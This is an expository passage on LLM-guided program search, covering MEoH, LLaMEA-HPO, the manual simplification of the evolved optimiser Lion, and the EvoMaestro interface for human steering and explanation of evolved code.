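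MEoH also has difficulty detecting when programs use similar logic but different code, according to *Pareto-Grid-Guided Large Language Models for Fast and High-Quality Heuristics Design* (2025). MEoH compares code structure, so it can treat two versions of one idea as different programs. Its list of ten programs may therefore offer fewer than ten ideas.

### Taking the constants out of the code

Since so many edits only change numbers, another remedy is to leave the numbers to a separate optimiser. LLaMEA-HPO, a version of LLaMEA, has the language model list every adjustable number at the top of the function. An ordinary optimiser then finds good values, leaving the language model to work on the program's structure. LLM-SR divides the work on equations in much the same way.

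On the travelling salesman task, van Stein and colleagues found that LLaMEA-HPO came close to the best possible solution within its first 20 programs, while EoH took longer. The separate optimiser may not be the only reason, because the two systems differ in other ways. Van Stein and colleagues also didn't isolate the optimiser's effect on program length. The optimiser should still make programs easier to read, because the constants have names, are all in one place, and clearly came from tuning.

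### How an evolved program became Lion

A person can also shorten a program after the search has finished. The best-known example is Lion, a rule for updating a neural network's weights during training. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) started from AdamW, a standard optimiser, and evolved it by inserting, deleting or changing one statement at a time.

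By the end of a search, about 70% of the statements in a typical program had no effect on its output. The researchers allowed this because useless code can become useful after a later change, as padding in equations can. Software can find these statements by tracing which calculations feed into the output. Removing them cut the programs to about a third of their length.

The program that became Lion still had 12 statements after this step, and the researchers cut it to six by hand. In the table, g is the gradient, which measures how the error changes with each weight, and m and v are running averages of past gradients.

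| Evolved code | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| m = cosh(update) | removed | the next round overwrites m before using it |
| g = clip(g, lr), then g = arcsin(g) | removed | results were no worse without them |
| m2 = m × m, then abs_m = √m2, then update = m / abs_m | replaced with update = sign(m) | both give 1 for a positive m and −1 for a negative m |
| two linked running averages, m and v | merged into one | v only changes how the running average m is updated, so the program doesn't need to store it separately |

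The last change takes some algebra. With rounded constants, the evolved program first calculated m = 0.1g + 0.9v and then set the new v to −0.1g + 1.1m. The negative weight on the latest gradient looks strange, but substituting the first formula into the second gives

new v = 0.01g + 0.99v

which is an ordinary running average with a long memory. With the program's exact constants, the weights would be about 0.003 and 0.997, so Lion is a close relative of the evolved program rather than an exact copy.

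If m now stands for the single running average that remains, Lion's main calculation is

update = sign(0.1g + 0.9m)

Lion moves every weight by the same amount at each step, apart from a standard term that shrinks the weights, and the gradients determine only the direction. A reader can also see that Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average instead of two.

Lion made some image classifiers up to 2% more accurate than AdamW did, though on some large language and image-text datasets the difference was not significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that keeping only the sign adds noise, which helps a network do well on new data. They point to an image model that made more errors on its training data with Lion but was 2% more accurate on new images, which is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it.

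Lion, which Goldie and colleagues call interpretable, is probably not a typical evolved program, because Chen and colleagues chose it from many candidates partly for its simplicity. Careful reading was also not enough to justify some of the cuts. For example, they had to train networks without arcsin to know that it was unnecessary. A search can do some of this cutting itself if it continues with insertions switched off, so that programs can change or shrink but not grow.

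### Letting people steer

People can also step in while the search is running. For *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) first watched eight engineers and researchers explore a ShinkaEvolve run of 50 programs. The participants said they couldn't tell from the code and scores what strategy each program used. Two found the language model's short notes about each edit the most helpful information, but the notes were easy to miss. Another researcher, a frequent ShinkaEvolve user, regularly pasted its code into ChatGPT and asked for the main idea.

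EvoMaestro displays these notes prominently and groups programs by the reasoning behind them rather than by code similarity. Users can suggest a change, merge two programs, or ban a program from becoming a parent.

In a demonstration, one of the paper's authors used EvoMaestro for about 16 hours over seven days to plan data traffic in a large computing cluster. The researcher noticed that the best program never ran for more than 20 of its 50 allowed seconds and told the model to make it keep searching until time ran out. The score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500, and merging the new program with another raised it to 45,000. The researcher also applied a form of parsimony pressure by banning a program whose lineage had become much more complicated for little gain. A person can judge such complexity by more than a line count. The final score was 45,800, but there was no matching run without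 a person, so it is unclear how much the steering helped.

Twelve people then tried both EvoMaestro and ShinkaEvolve's own interface. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated their understanding of the search at 6.2 on average with EvoMaestro and 4.65 with ShinkaEvolve. They also reported a lower mental workload with EvoMaestro. Liang and colleagues did not compare the quality of the programs produced with each interface.

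### Can a language model explain the code?

The participants gave their highest rating, a median of 7 out of 7, to a chat feature in which a language model explains the programs. One participant found its answers too wordy and didn't use it. Liang and colleagues warn that such explanations may be "plausible yet incorrect", and that experts may miss the errors, especially outside their own field. They did not measure how often this happens.

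The closest measurement comes from EvoTrace, where one author labelled 200 edits without seeing the language model's labels. The author and the model chose exactly the same set of labels for 74.5% of the edits. Naming the type of an edit is easier than explaining why it raises the score, so full explanations may be wrong more often.

One way to check an explanation of why a program works is to remove the part said to be responsible and run the evaluator again. If the score stays the same, the explanation is doubtful, though another part of the program may be doing the same job. This check takes seconds for a packing rule but can take days for an optimiser like Lion, because it requires training a network again each time.
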